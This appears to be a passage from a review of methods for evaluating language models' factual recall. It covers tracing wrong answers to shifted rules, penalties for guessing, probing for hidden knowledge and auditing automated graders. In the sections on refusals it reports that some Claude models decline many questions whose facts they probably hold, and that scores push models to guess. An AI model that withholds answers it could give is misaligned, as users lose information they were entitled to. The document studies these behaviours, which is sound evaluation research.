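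### Matching a wrong answer to every rule that fits

Assigning each reply to one category hides the other explanations. Feng (2026), in *GT-FENG*, therefore proposes recording all of them. The name stands for General Theory of Factual Evaluation and Normative Grounding. It applies to facts that are set by a rule, and describes each rule by four coordinates:

- q is the quantity, such as the income limit for parents.
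- j is the jurisdiction.
- t is the time.
- d is the definition, which includes the reporting convention.

G(q, j, t, d) is the value that the rule sets. A question asks for one combination, (Q, J, T, D), and an answer A is correct if A = G(Q, J, T, D). If it is wrong, a program searches the documented rules, R, for every other combination with the value A. The results form the match set, M. Each match has a shift label made up of the letters of the coordinates that differ from the question. For Claude's answer of 41% in Oklahoma, the match set includes these rules:

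| Documented rule with the value 41% | What differs from the question | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa's current standard | Jurisdiction | J |
| Oklahoma's standard in 2018 | Time | T |
| Oklahoma's standard in 2022, with the disregard added | Time and definition | TD |

If all the matches have the same shift, the answer is labeled with that shift. If they have different shifts, as here, it is shift-ambiguous. If there are no matches, it is unmatched.

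An answer can also have a clear label but several possible sources. GPT gave 305% as the limit for pregnancy in Massachusetts, where the correct figure is 205%. Missouri and West Virginia both have a limit of 305%, so the label is J, but the number could have come from either state. It may also have come from neither, since the model may have got one digit of 205 wrong.

Such cases are common. When every edition from 2018 to 2024 is included, 33 of Claude's 62 repeated wrong answers and 32 of GPT's 68 were shift-ambiguous. More than one source was possible for 35 of Claude's and 38 of GPT's. A source here is one state's rule under one definition, regardless of year.

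### Why a shared value cannot be traced

Feng proves that no method can reliably trace an answer to one source using only the question, the answer and the documented rules. Suppose that in one case Claude answered 41% because it recalled Iowa's standard, and in another because it recalled Oklahoma's from 2018. The question, answer and rules are the same in both cases, so any such method must name the same source in both. Whether it names Iowa or Oklahoma, it is wrong in one of them.

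The proof does not depend on anything about Medicaid or language models, and a better grader could not get around it. But researchers can still use other evidence. They could ask the model for Iowa's limit and for Oklahoma's limit in 2018. If the model gave 41% for only one of them, that one would be the more likely source. The model's other errors are also evidence. On the parent questions, Feng's order assigned 12 of Claude's repeated errors to the state's own past and three to other states. This makes an old Oklahoma figure somewhat more plausible, although the order itself favours that explanation.

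The proof also does not establish the source of an answer that has only one match. The model could have guessed the number or learned it from a document outside the reference set.

### A baseline for coincidence

GT-FENG estimates how many matches would occur by chance. It first counts the wrong answers whose matches all belong to the category of interest, such as the current figures of other states, and calls this number O. The program then replaces each wrong answer with nearby numbers and calculates what share of them would also have counted toward O. If the answer is 218, for example, the program tries 215, 216, 217, 219, 220 and 221. If two of these six would have counted, the answer adds 2/6 to N, the number expected by chance. The program skips the correct answer. It also skips shifts of exactly five points, because they would only change how the disregard is treated.

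The excess, E = O − N, estimates how many matches are not coincidences. To calculate a p-value, the program repeatedly moves every wrong answer by a small random amount and records how often the count reaches O.

The Medicaid counts need this check, but the paper defines it without reporting N or E for those data. Even if it did, the baseline could be too low. Real limits cluster at values such as 205% and 305%, because legislators like round numbers and the disregard adds five percentage points. A model that had learned only this pattern would match real limits more often than the neighbouring numbers do, so its guesses would look like recall of other states' rules.

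### One domain and a general theory

Feng presents GT-FENG as the first general framework of its kind for law, policy and other areas governed by rules. The formal results apply that widely because they concern only sets of values. For example, adding rules to the reference set can never reduce the number of matches. Once the first set includes all the current figures of other states, adding more rules can also never increase the number of answers that match only those figures. The falling counts in the Medicaid study had to follow this pattern, so they illustrate the theory but could not have contradicted it.

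The evidence for the method comes from one programme in one country, with three numerical quantities, two models and 130 repeated wrong answers. Its usefulness elsewhere would need to be tested. Feng acknowledges this, and describes the examples for other kinds of facts as illustrations.

Medicaid limits suit the method unusually well because they are exact numbers with many different values, and an official data book records their history. Yes-or-no rules are much harder to use. If a model wrongly answers that employers in some state need not provide paid leave, its answer matches every state without such a rule, so the match set is large and gives little evidence of the error's source. The framework compares lists as whole sets, so a model that omits one condition out of six will usually match nothing.

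The four coordinates may not be enough either. An economic figure has one date for the month it describes and another for its release, and a revised figure keeps the first date but has a new release date. Feng allows researchers to add coordinates for cases like this. But each addition requires more documentation, and a missing record can hide the source of a wrong answer. In the simplest Medicaid count, missing Oklahoma figures made an answer from the state's own past look like a confusion with Iowa.

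### Asking another model what went wrong

Other researchers use a language model to classify the error in each failed answer. In *Diagnosing Failures in Large Language Models' Answers*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) defined 15 types of error in six groups. Human annotators labelled 21,702 answers, of which 8,026 contained errors, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on most of them. On the rest, its labels matched the human ones with a micro-F1 of 0.829, compared with 0.731 for GPT-4.

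Xu and colleagues' scheme has two types for errors of knowledge. "Hallucination" means that the text is inconsistent with the facts or the user's input, and "incorrect answers" means that a reply to an objective question does not match the correct answer. Claude's 41% for Oklahoma could reasonably get either label. Either would only repeat the grader's finding that the answer is wrong, without showing whether the figure was old or belonged to another state. The scheme also gives each answer only one label, which Xu and colleagues list as a limitation.

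Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, derived their error categories from the data. They used a model to describe the first major mistake in each of about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 sets of questions. The model then grouped these descriptions into 17 categories, including logical errors, missing elements and wrong unit conversions. All factual errors fall into one category.

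To check the labels, the researchers showed a second model each error with its assigned category and a random alternative, and the model picked the assigned category 92% of the time. This test is fairly easy, because random choice would score 50% and many alternatives, such as a misused software tool, would be obviously wrong for an error about history. The result does not show that the second model would have picked the same category from all 17.

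The two approaches suit different tasks. A judge model can find the step where a long calculation went wrong, even though no table of possible answers exists for such a calculation. It has little evidence to use when the reply is only a number, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out many tasks whose answers come without an explanation. Feng's method works without an explanation, but it needs a complete record of the values the number might represent.

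A judge model could also use that record. Given the match set for Oklahoma, it could report that 41% matches two earlier Oklahoma figures and Iowa's current one. But it could not choose among the three from the number alone, even if it gave a confident explanation.

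## Scoring guesses, refusals and facts a model fails to state

A model that cannot recall when a town was founded can guess a year or decline to answer, and test makers disagree about how to score each choice. If a wrong answer scores the same as a refusal, a model can raise its score by always guessing. If wrong answers lose marks, a model that often declines can outscore one that gives more right answers. Neither rule shows whether a model that fails to answer has the fact stored in its weights. Finding that out takes a different kind of experiment.

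### Five scores

Let c be the number of questions answered correctly, i the number answered incorrectly and a the number not attempted. The grader for AA-Omniscience has a fourth mark, partially correct, for an accurate answer at the wrong level of detail. For example, one of its questions has the gold answer 24.8, and a reply of "25" would get this mark. Let p be the number of partially correct replies, which is zero in SimpleQA, and n the total number of questions.

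| Score | Formula | An extra guess improves the score if its chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / n | Above zero |
| Accuracy given an attempt | c / (c + i) | Above the current score |
| SimpleQA's F1 | 2c / (n + c + i) | Above half the current score |
| AA-Omniscience index | 100(c − i) / n | Above 50% |
| Hallucination rate | i / (i + p + a) | Never high enough |

The F1 formula is the harmonic mean of the two scores above it. The last column follows from the formulas, assuming the model would otherwise have left the question unanswered. F1 discourages only guesses that are very unlikely to be right. A model with an F1 of 28% raises its score on average with any guess that has more than a 14% chance of being right. The hallucination rate, for which lower is better, has the opposite bias because no guess can lower it. Even a right guess raises it slightly, by removing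 an abstention from the denominator.

The first two scores also set limits on how accurate a model would be if it had to answer every question. Its accuracy would lie between its present accuracy and its accuracy given an attempt, provided it did no better on the questions it would have declined than on the others. For Claude Opus 4 on SimpleQA Verified, these limits are 19.2% and 54.1%.

### A ranking that reverses

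The table gives more detail on the two models from SimpleQA Verified whose ranking depends on which score is used. The figures come from Haas and colleagues, except for the number of incorrect replies and the last two rows, which follow from the other figures.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 34.4 | 19.2 |
| Incorrect | 62.6 | 16.3 |
| Not attempted | 3.0 | 64.5 |
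| F1 | 34.9 | 28.3 |
| Correct minus incorrect | −28.2 | +2.9 |
| Hallucination rate | 95% | 20% |

GPT-4o scores higher than Claude Opus 4 on F1 but much lower when each wrong answer cancels a right one. It attempted 61.5 more questions, and gave 15.2 more right answers and 46.3 more wrong ones. The two models would tie if each wrong answer deducted about a third of a mark (15.2 divided by 46.3). The choice between them therefore depends on whether one more right answer is worth about three more wrong ones. It may be worth it to someone who checks every answer, but is unlikely to be to someone looking up the dose of a drug.

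Adding a penalty after the test is also a little unfair to GPT-4o, which might have declined more questions if its instructions had mentioned the penalty.

### AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues avoid this problem by matching the instructions to the scoring. They tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and explain that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. The index subtracts a mark for each wrong answer.

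When Jackson and colleagues introduced the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 4.8, although its accuracy of 36% was slightly below the 39% of GPT-5 at high effort, a setting that makes the model reason more before it replies. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, which brought its score down to about −10. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but say it is not a practical problem, because every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

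Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use since October 2026, calls the index the net score, and the best model now reaches 54. The same page gives the hallucination rates for the two Gemini models in the table below. The other two published rates come from the firm's posts "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026), for Claude Opus 5.5, and "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026), for GPT-6.2 Astra. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two figures in the row.

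| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Maximum | about 69% | 68% | 46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | about 65% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | about 59% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | – | – |

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to answer about 35% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to half of those. Its hallucination rate is therefore 50%, but it gave wrong answers to about 17% of all questions. That share is about 22% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the net score even though both Claude models answered more questions correctly.

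The denominator excludes correct answers because the hallucination rate is meant to show what a model does when it lacks the answer. Suppose two models never abstain, and one has learned the answers to 90 of 100 questions and the other to 20. The first gets 10% of the questions wrong and the second 80%, but this difference comes entirely from what they have learned. Both have a hallucination rate of 100%, which correctly reflects that neither abstains.

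This choice of denominator has two drawbacks. Each model's rate covers a different set of questions, which for a strong model are mostly the hardest ones. The rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that small can have a low rate only by declining to answer nearly all the questions it doesn't know, which probably make up most of the test.

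Differences in reasoning effort also make the table's comparisons less exact. Each developer defines its own settings, so "maximum" for one model and "high" for another may involve different amounts of reasoning. Comparisons over time also need care, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' net scores but should have affected hallucination rates less, since those rates are calculated only over questions the model didn't answer correctly.

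### Does scoring teach models to guess?

Jackson and colleagues chose to penalise wrong answers partly because of an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025). Under plain accuracy, an abstention scores zero, while a guess scores a mark if it is right. A model that picks one of 20 plausible founding years will be right about once in 20 attempts, so on 1,000 such questions it will score about 50 marks more than a model that abstains. Developers use test scores to decide which changes to training to keep, so if most tests reward guessing, they will tend to keep changes that make models guess. Jackson and colleagues wrote in their launch announcement that every major evaluation dataset had contributed to the problem.

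The arithmetic is indisputable, but it does not show how much of models' guessing comes from this incentive. Models from developers who face the same tests behave very differently. Li took the questions that models failed in the three hardest tiers of IKP and calculated the share in which they gave a wrong answer instead of refusing. The share was 98% to 99% for GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, 89% to 97% for Google's smaller Gemma models and 11% on average for Anthropic's Claude models. It was 3% to 4% for the small versions of GPT-5, so OpenAI had sharply reduced guessing in some models before AA-Omniscience existed.

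A model can guess less often without giving fewer correct answers. In September 2026, before the change of version, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum effort. It found that accuracy had not fallen as a result. Developers therefore have considerable control over how often their models guess. The incentive to guess may explain why some of them did not use that control sooner.

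### The case against a penalty

Li uses the scores to estimate model size, so two models that know the same facts should get the same score even if one guesses more. A penalty for wrong answers would interfere with this, so Li scores both wrong answers and refusals as zero. This also leaves researchers no penalty to adjust, which Li argues would let them choose the result. Li would accept a penalty only if it clearly improved the estimates.

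To test this, Li applied several penalties to the saved replies and refitted the line between scores and model sizes each time. The second column of the table shows the probability of being right above which a guess raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses w marks, this probability is w / (1 + w).

| Marks lost for a wrong answer | Guess pays above | R² | 90% margin (factor) | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
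|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.910 | 3.20 | 5.3 trillion | 3.5 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 0.54 trillion |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.936 | 2.64 | 4.6 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 0.76 trillion |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.935 | 2.65 | 5.2 trillion | 4.9 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 0.92 trillion |
| 1 | 50% | 0.934 | 2.68 | 5.7 trillion | 4.8 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| 2 | 67% | 0.920 | 2.99 | 5.4 trillion | 5.8 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

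Penalizing wrong answers hardly changes the fit, but it changes some of the estimates by a factor of two to three. Without a penalty, GPT-4.1 appears to have four times as many parameters as Claude Opus 4.7. With a penalty of one mark, they appear to be the same size. GPT-4.1 almost never refuses to answer and Claude Opus 4.7 often does, so the penalty lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1 and raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7.

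Li concludes that a penalty does not improve the estimates enough to justify it. This is debatable, since a quarter-mark penalty narrows the margin from a factor of 3.20 to 2.64, a larger gain than Li got from removing the questions with ambiguous names. But when Li predicted the size of each open model from the others, the penalty left the typical error unchanged at a factor of 1.48. The stronger argument for Li's rule is that it has no penalty size to tune.

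The size estimates also depend heavily on whether the researcher raises negative scores to zero, which leaves more room for tuning. A model can score below zero in a hard tier if it guesses badly and wrong answers are penalized. Raising these scores to zero helps small models that guess a lot, which flattens the fitted line, so the same lead in score corresponds to a larger difference in size. With a penalty of one mark, the estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.9 trillion parameters if negative scores are raised to zero and 1.5 trillion if they are not. An earlier version of Li's paper described leaving negative scores unchanged but raised them to zero. Two outside readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, found the mismatch and showed how sensitive the estimates were to the penalty, and Li then dropped the penalty.

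In the earlier version, the penalty also brought every model's score close to zero in the hardest tier, because wrong answers cancelled out right ones. A model that gets 20% of the questions right and 20% wrong has a net score of zero, just like a model that refuses them all. Li mistook these low scores for a ceiling that no model had passed. Without the penalty, the median score in this tier is about 8%, and the best models reach 22% to 28%.

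Those scores overstate the models' knowledge. Li accepts that some of the right answers are lucky guesses and that nine of the questions are too easy for the tier. Models can also gain marks by guessing a researcher's subfield. Half of the tier's questions ask about a computer scientist, and naming the right subfield earns half a mark even without supporting detail. Computer security is the most common subfield, with 62 of the 345 researchers in the whole test. If the proportion is similar in the hardest tier, a model that answered "computer security" every time would score about 4.5% there without recognising any of the names.

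### When refusals look like ignorance

The main weakness of scoring without a penalty is that a model loses marks when it declines to state a fact it could have recalled. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% on IKP, 21.5 points below its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the fifth tier, the newer model refused 85% of the questions and the older one 15%. On Li's fitted line, a tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 points, so the gap would imply that the newer model is more than 20 times smaller.

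Li attributes most of the gap to refusals, assuming that the newer model knows at least as much as the older one. This is plausible, but Li says the data cannot prove it. Later Claude models show a similar pattern. Estimates for Opus models run without extra reasoning fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 0.54 trillion for 4.7 and 0.24 trillion for 4.8, while refusals become more common. Li treats all such estimates as lower limits.

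The wording of the test probably makes this worse. Each of the 345 questions about researchers, which make up half of the fifth tier, ends with an instruction to say so if the model does not know the person. A model that follows this instruction gets no credit, while one that guesses the subfield can get half marks. AA-Omniscience also includes an instruction to abstain when unsure, but its score rewards abstaining.

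A refusal also gives researchers less evidence than a wrong answer does. They can compare a wrong answer with earlier values of the same fact, as Nicolaysen did for Norwegian law.

### Is the fact absent or only unstated?

Researchers have tried several ways to find facts that a model has stored but does not state in an ordinary test. Each method gives the model some kind of help, which limits what a success can prove.

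| Method | Help the model receives | What success can show |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the output to listed names | A list of possible answers | The model favours the right name over the others on the list |
| Allow reasoning before the reply | More computation | The model can reach the answer unaided, by recalling it or working it out |
| Supply the original context | The text that comes before the fact in its source | The model can produce the fact when it has strong cues |
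| Read the model's internal states | Candidate answers and a trained classifier | The internal states help to tell right answers from wrong ones |

### Restricting the output to listed names

El Hamdani and colleagues developed the first method, retrieval-constrained decoding, and tested it on their YAGO-QA questions. For each question, a program collects every object that YAGO lists for the relation. If the question asks which teams a footballer has played for, the list contains every team that YAGO gives for any player. The program arranges the names in a tree where names that begin alike share a branch. The model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the program allows only tokens that continue a name in the tree. After "Paris Saint-", for example, the model can continue only with the rest of a listed name. When a name is complete, the model can stop or add another.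 The method doesn't change the model's weights.

The next table gives two Llama 3.1 models' scores on the version of F1 for lists. In the middle column, the model could choose from all 3.6 million suitable names in YAGO, whatever the relation.

| Model | No restriction | Any of 3.6 million names | Names listed for the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 20.8% | 29.1% | 33.0% |
| 70 billion parameters | 32.3% | 35.8% | 46.0% |

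With the short lists, the smaller model slightly outscored the unrestricted larger one. El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests underestimate what models know, but their comparison suggests that this explains only part of the gain. Forcing the larger model to use standard names added 3.5 points, and narrowing the list to one relation added another 10.2. The narrower list rules out many wrong answers, like the options in a multiple-choice test. For the smaller model, the standard names accounted for 8.3 of the 12.2 points gained.

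Some of the gain is also due to strict marking of the unrestricted replies. Asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, an unrestricted model answered "marble". Exact match rejected this because the gold answer was "Tuckahoe marble", but a more flexible grader might have given it at least partial credit. In other cases, the restriction changed the answer. An unrestricted model gave Punjabi as the language of the television series *Choti Sarrdaarni*, while the restricted one correctly gave Hindi.

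Lucky guesses cannot explain much of the result, because always giving the most common answer for a relation scores only 5.1%. The method shows that the models favour many right answers that they fail to write in the expected form, but not that they could have produced those answers without the list. It requires control over each step of the output, so outside researchers cannot usually apply it to closed models.

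### Reasoning before the reply

Reasoning gives a model no outside information. Li compared 30 models with and without reasoning on IKP and found that it raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average. The changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and only 18 of the 30 models improved. The benefit was greatest in the third and fourth tiers and disappeared in the seventh. Li takes this as evidence that reasoning helps a model find stored facts but cannot supply missing ones.

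The average may understate the effect of reasoning on recall. Li suspects that many of the losses occurred because models refused more questions when they reasoned, and a refusal scores zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro's gain, the largest, may overstate the effect, since Li considers its score without reasoning unusually low for a model of its size.

### Supplying the original context

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found a much larger benefit from reasoning, using a test that tries to separate storage from recall. The test covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, the researchers switched reasoning off and gave a model the text that precedes the fact in its article, usually about 100 words. The model had to complete the sentence in one task and answer a question in the other. The researchers counted a fact as encoded (stored) if more than half of the gradable replies were right on at least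 one of the two tasks.

The recall test has four questions, two in each direction, which the model answers without seeing the text. For example, one question is where the band Oasis played its first show, and the reverse is which band played its first show at that club. A model counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four correctly.

By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning and 11% or 12% with it. In models built for it, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most about 20% of those not encoded. Reasoning also made the replies more consistently right. The researchers argue that the replies should have become less consistent if reasoning mainly produced more varied guesses.

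The rules create part of the gap between storage and recall, because storage requires only one success out of two, while recall requires four out of four. If a model had a 92% chance of passing each task, with or without the Wikipedia text, and its results were independent, it would appear to have encoded 99% of the facts but to know only 72% of them. Results for the same fact are far from independent, so the real distortion must be smaller. Some of the gap remains when only the two direct questions count, since GPT-5 still missed about 17% of the facts it had encoded.

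The Wikipedia text may also help a model work out a fact it has not stored. The researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from the text, but a hundred words about a person can narrow down a date or place considerably.

Facts about popular and less popular subjects were compared under the same rules. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group and 63.3% in the second. A low score on obscure subjects may therefore be due more to difficulty recalling stored facts than to facts the model never stored.

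This may not hold for more obscure facts. The researchers describe their facts as relatively prominent, and a model that has stored nearly all of them may have stored few of those in IKP's hardest tier. That would help explain why reasoning made no difference on that tier. It also helps reconcile the two studies' results on reasoning, as does the fact that Li's average includes many weaker models and counts every refusal as a failure.

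### Looking inside the model

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts in a model's internal states, the numbers that it computes on the way to its output. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they pair every right candidate answer with every wrong one and calculate

K = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher score) / (all pairs).

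Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. If the right answer scores higher in five of them, K is 0.83. Perfect knowledge means K is 1.

The value of K depends on how the answers are scored. An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to words, such as the probability of writing the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score comes from a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal states whether an answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external one.

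The researchers tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, which asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a record label or an author. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and they added the gold answer if it was missing. The internal score gave a higher K for all three models, by a relative average of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 and 14% for Llama 3.

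On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the gold answer above every wrong candidate, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Sampling more answers would hardly help with such facts. When the researchers used the classifier to choose among the answers the model produced, accuracy was 12% higher, in relative terms, than with the model's single default answer. They estimate that it could have risen by a further 40% if the model had produced the gold answers missing from its attempts.

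The classifier learned from about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds, while the external scores involved no such training. None of the facts in the test were in its training set, so it could not have memorised them. But it could have learned general signs of a likely answer, such as what the names of record labels tend to look like, and this might account for some of the gap. The large difference between Gemma 2 and Llama 3 also makes it risky to apply the average to other models, especially current ones, which are much larger.

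A closed-book test meant to predict what users will see should give no marks for hidden knowledge, even if the model has it. An answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts does not help someone who asks once. But a score of zero is misleading for a researcher who wants to know whether the model needs more training data or a better way of using what it has already learned.

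## Estimating true accuracy from an audited sample

Rechecking every reply would show exactly how far a score is off, but it takes too long for a test with thousands of questions. Checking a random sample of the marks takes much less work and is enough to estimate how many right answers were marked wrong and how many wrong ones were marked right. The estimate includes errors caused by faulty gold answers as well as grader mistakes, if the checkers look up the facts instead of just comparing each reply with the gold answer.

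### Designing the audit

The auditor divides the replies into those marked right and those marked wrong, and draws a random sample from each group. The samples are random because errors are more common among marks that look suspicious, so the error rate from checking only those can't be applied to the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most methods for combining human and automatic marks assume that earlier results do not influence the choice of what to check.

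The checkers should see the question and the answer, but not the original mark or the model's name. Kamalloo and colleagues also hid whether an answer was a model's reply or the gold answer, so their checkers had no reason to defer to the gold answer. Two people should look up each answer independently, and the auditor should report how often they agree. In that study, the two checkers' agreement had a kappa of 0.73. Most disagreements were about questions that were ambiguous, asked for a list or had answers that change over time.

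A third person can settle some disagreements, but other questions have no clear answer. The "debatable" label that Scales and colleagues used means checkers don't have to force a verdict, but dropping debatable cases can hide a lot of uncertainty. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) had one person check the labels of 200 photographs from a test of image classifiers. The checker could not decide on 60 of them and found wrong labels on 10% of the other 140. The share of wrong labels among all 200 is therefore 7% if all 60 undecided labels are counted as correct, and 37% if they are all counted as wrong. It is safer to report a score with the debatable cases counted each way.

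When the checkers overturn a mark, they should also record the cause, such as a faulty or outdated gold answer, a different convention or a grader mistake. People agree less on the specific cause than on where the fault lies. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a data-engineering test for AI agents, had several people classify the same 50 failures. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.851 on whether the agent or the test was at fault and 0.755 on which of 14 categories applied.

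### Correcting the score

Suppose a grader marks 700 of a model's 1,000 answers right. An auditor then checks 100 of those 700 answers and 100 of the other 300.

| Original mark | Answers | Checked | Found to be right | Estimated right answers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 100 | 98 | 686 |
| Wrong | 300 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 118 | 746 |

The corrected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.746, or 74.6%. Statisticians call this a stratified estimate because it weights each group's result by the group's share of the test. Without the weights, the estimate would be 59% (118 out of 200), which is far too low because answers marked wrong make up half of the sample but only 30% of the test.

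The standard error combines the uncertainty from the two groups:

√(0.7² × 0.98 × 0.02 / 100 + 0.3² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) ≈ 0.0155

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±3 points. This is approximate, since finding two errors in 100 is compatible with a true error rate between about 0.2% and 7%. The interval also applies only to these 1,000 questions, and would be nearly ±4 points for accuracy on other questions of the same kind.

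Using the grader's marks makes the audit much more efficient. Checking 200 randomly chosen answers without them would have given an interval of about ±6 points.

### Why both groups need checking

Many audits examine only the answers marked wrong. In the example, such an audit would find the 60 right answers in that group but miss the 14 wrong answers among those marked right, giving an estimated accuracy of 76%. This estimate is close to the true figure because the grader rarely marks a wrong answer as right. If 10% of the answers marked right had been wrong, the audit would still have given 76%, but the true accuracy would have been 69%.

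Guo measured this effect on ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that an earlier classifier had failed to identify. Accepting labels that people later gave the images, as well as the original labels, raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only the new labels raised it from 64.3% to 65.3%, on a slightly smaller set of images. Under this stricter rule, the model gained credit for 26% of its apparent errors but lost credit for 13% of its apparent successes, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

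A one-sided audit also does not measure the error rate of the whole test. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revised test of questions about long documents, acknowledges this limit, since its audit covered only questions that one system had answered confidently and scored zero on. The error rate among failed questions can be very different from the overall rate. Guo found wrong labels on 61% of the images that 66 classifiers all got wrong, but on only 11.1% of the full set.

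### The Rogan–Gladen formula

A test maker who already knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake can correct a score without a new audit. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. It needs two rates:

- Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers that the grader marks right.
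- Specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that the grader marks wrong.

Let θ be the model's true accuracy and p the share of its answers marked right. These consist of right answers that the grader accepted and wrong answers that it also accepted, so

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the invented example, the grader accepted 686 of an estimated 746 right answers and rejected 240 of 254 wrong ones, so q₁ is 0.920 and q₀ is 0.945. The formula then gives 0.645 / 0.865, which is again 74.6%. The rates must come from the weighted estimates. The raw audit counts, 98 of 118 and 80 of 82, would give an accuracy of about 84%.

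The first equation also shows that grader mistakes raise low scores and lower high ones. A weak model gives many wrong answers that the grader might accept, and a strong model gives many right answers that it might reject. With this grader, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true accuracy of about 41%. For a more lenient grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, Lee, Zeng and colleagues put that point at 75%.

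The formula's main advantage is that its rates can sometimes be reused for another model. Suppose the same grader marks a weaker model whose true accuracy is 40%. It would mark about 40% of the answers right, and the formula would return 40%. Reusing the rates from the stratified audit would give 51%, because 20% of the original model's answers that were marked wrong were right, compared with only about 5% of the weaker model's. The stratified correction therefore needs a new audit for each model.

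### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new answers as on the calibration set, the answers marked by both a human and the grader. This assumption can fail if the calibration set is unrepresentative. For example, a grader that easily rejects absurd wrong answers may accept many plausible wrong ones, so a calibration set full of absurd answers would make its specificity look too high.

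It can also fail because models write differently. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro test. The formula's denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. With Mistral Large as the grader, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

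| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Raw marks | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula with the same rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula with separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The grader's raw marks put the wrong model ahead, and correcting both models with the same rates widened the gap, because the formula then divides the raw gap by J. This can enlarge the gap but cannot reverse it. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

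Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between models and its interval. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing one correction between models, but a small one does not prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction turned a true lead of 0.3 points for Gemma into a deficit of 8.9. These graders were much weaker than those that mark short answers against a reliable key, so errors this large are unlikely in a recall test, though smaller ones could still change which model comes out ahead in a close comparison.

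### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also combines a small human-checked sample with automatic marks for the whole test. It measures how far the sample differs from the rest and adjusts for that. One way to write the estimate is

θ = h + λ(p − s),

where h is the share of the sample that the checkers judged right, s is the share of the sample that the grader marked right, and p is the share of all answers that the grader marked right. The weight λ determines how much the grader's marks count.

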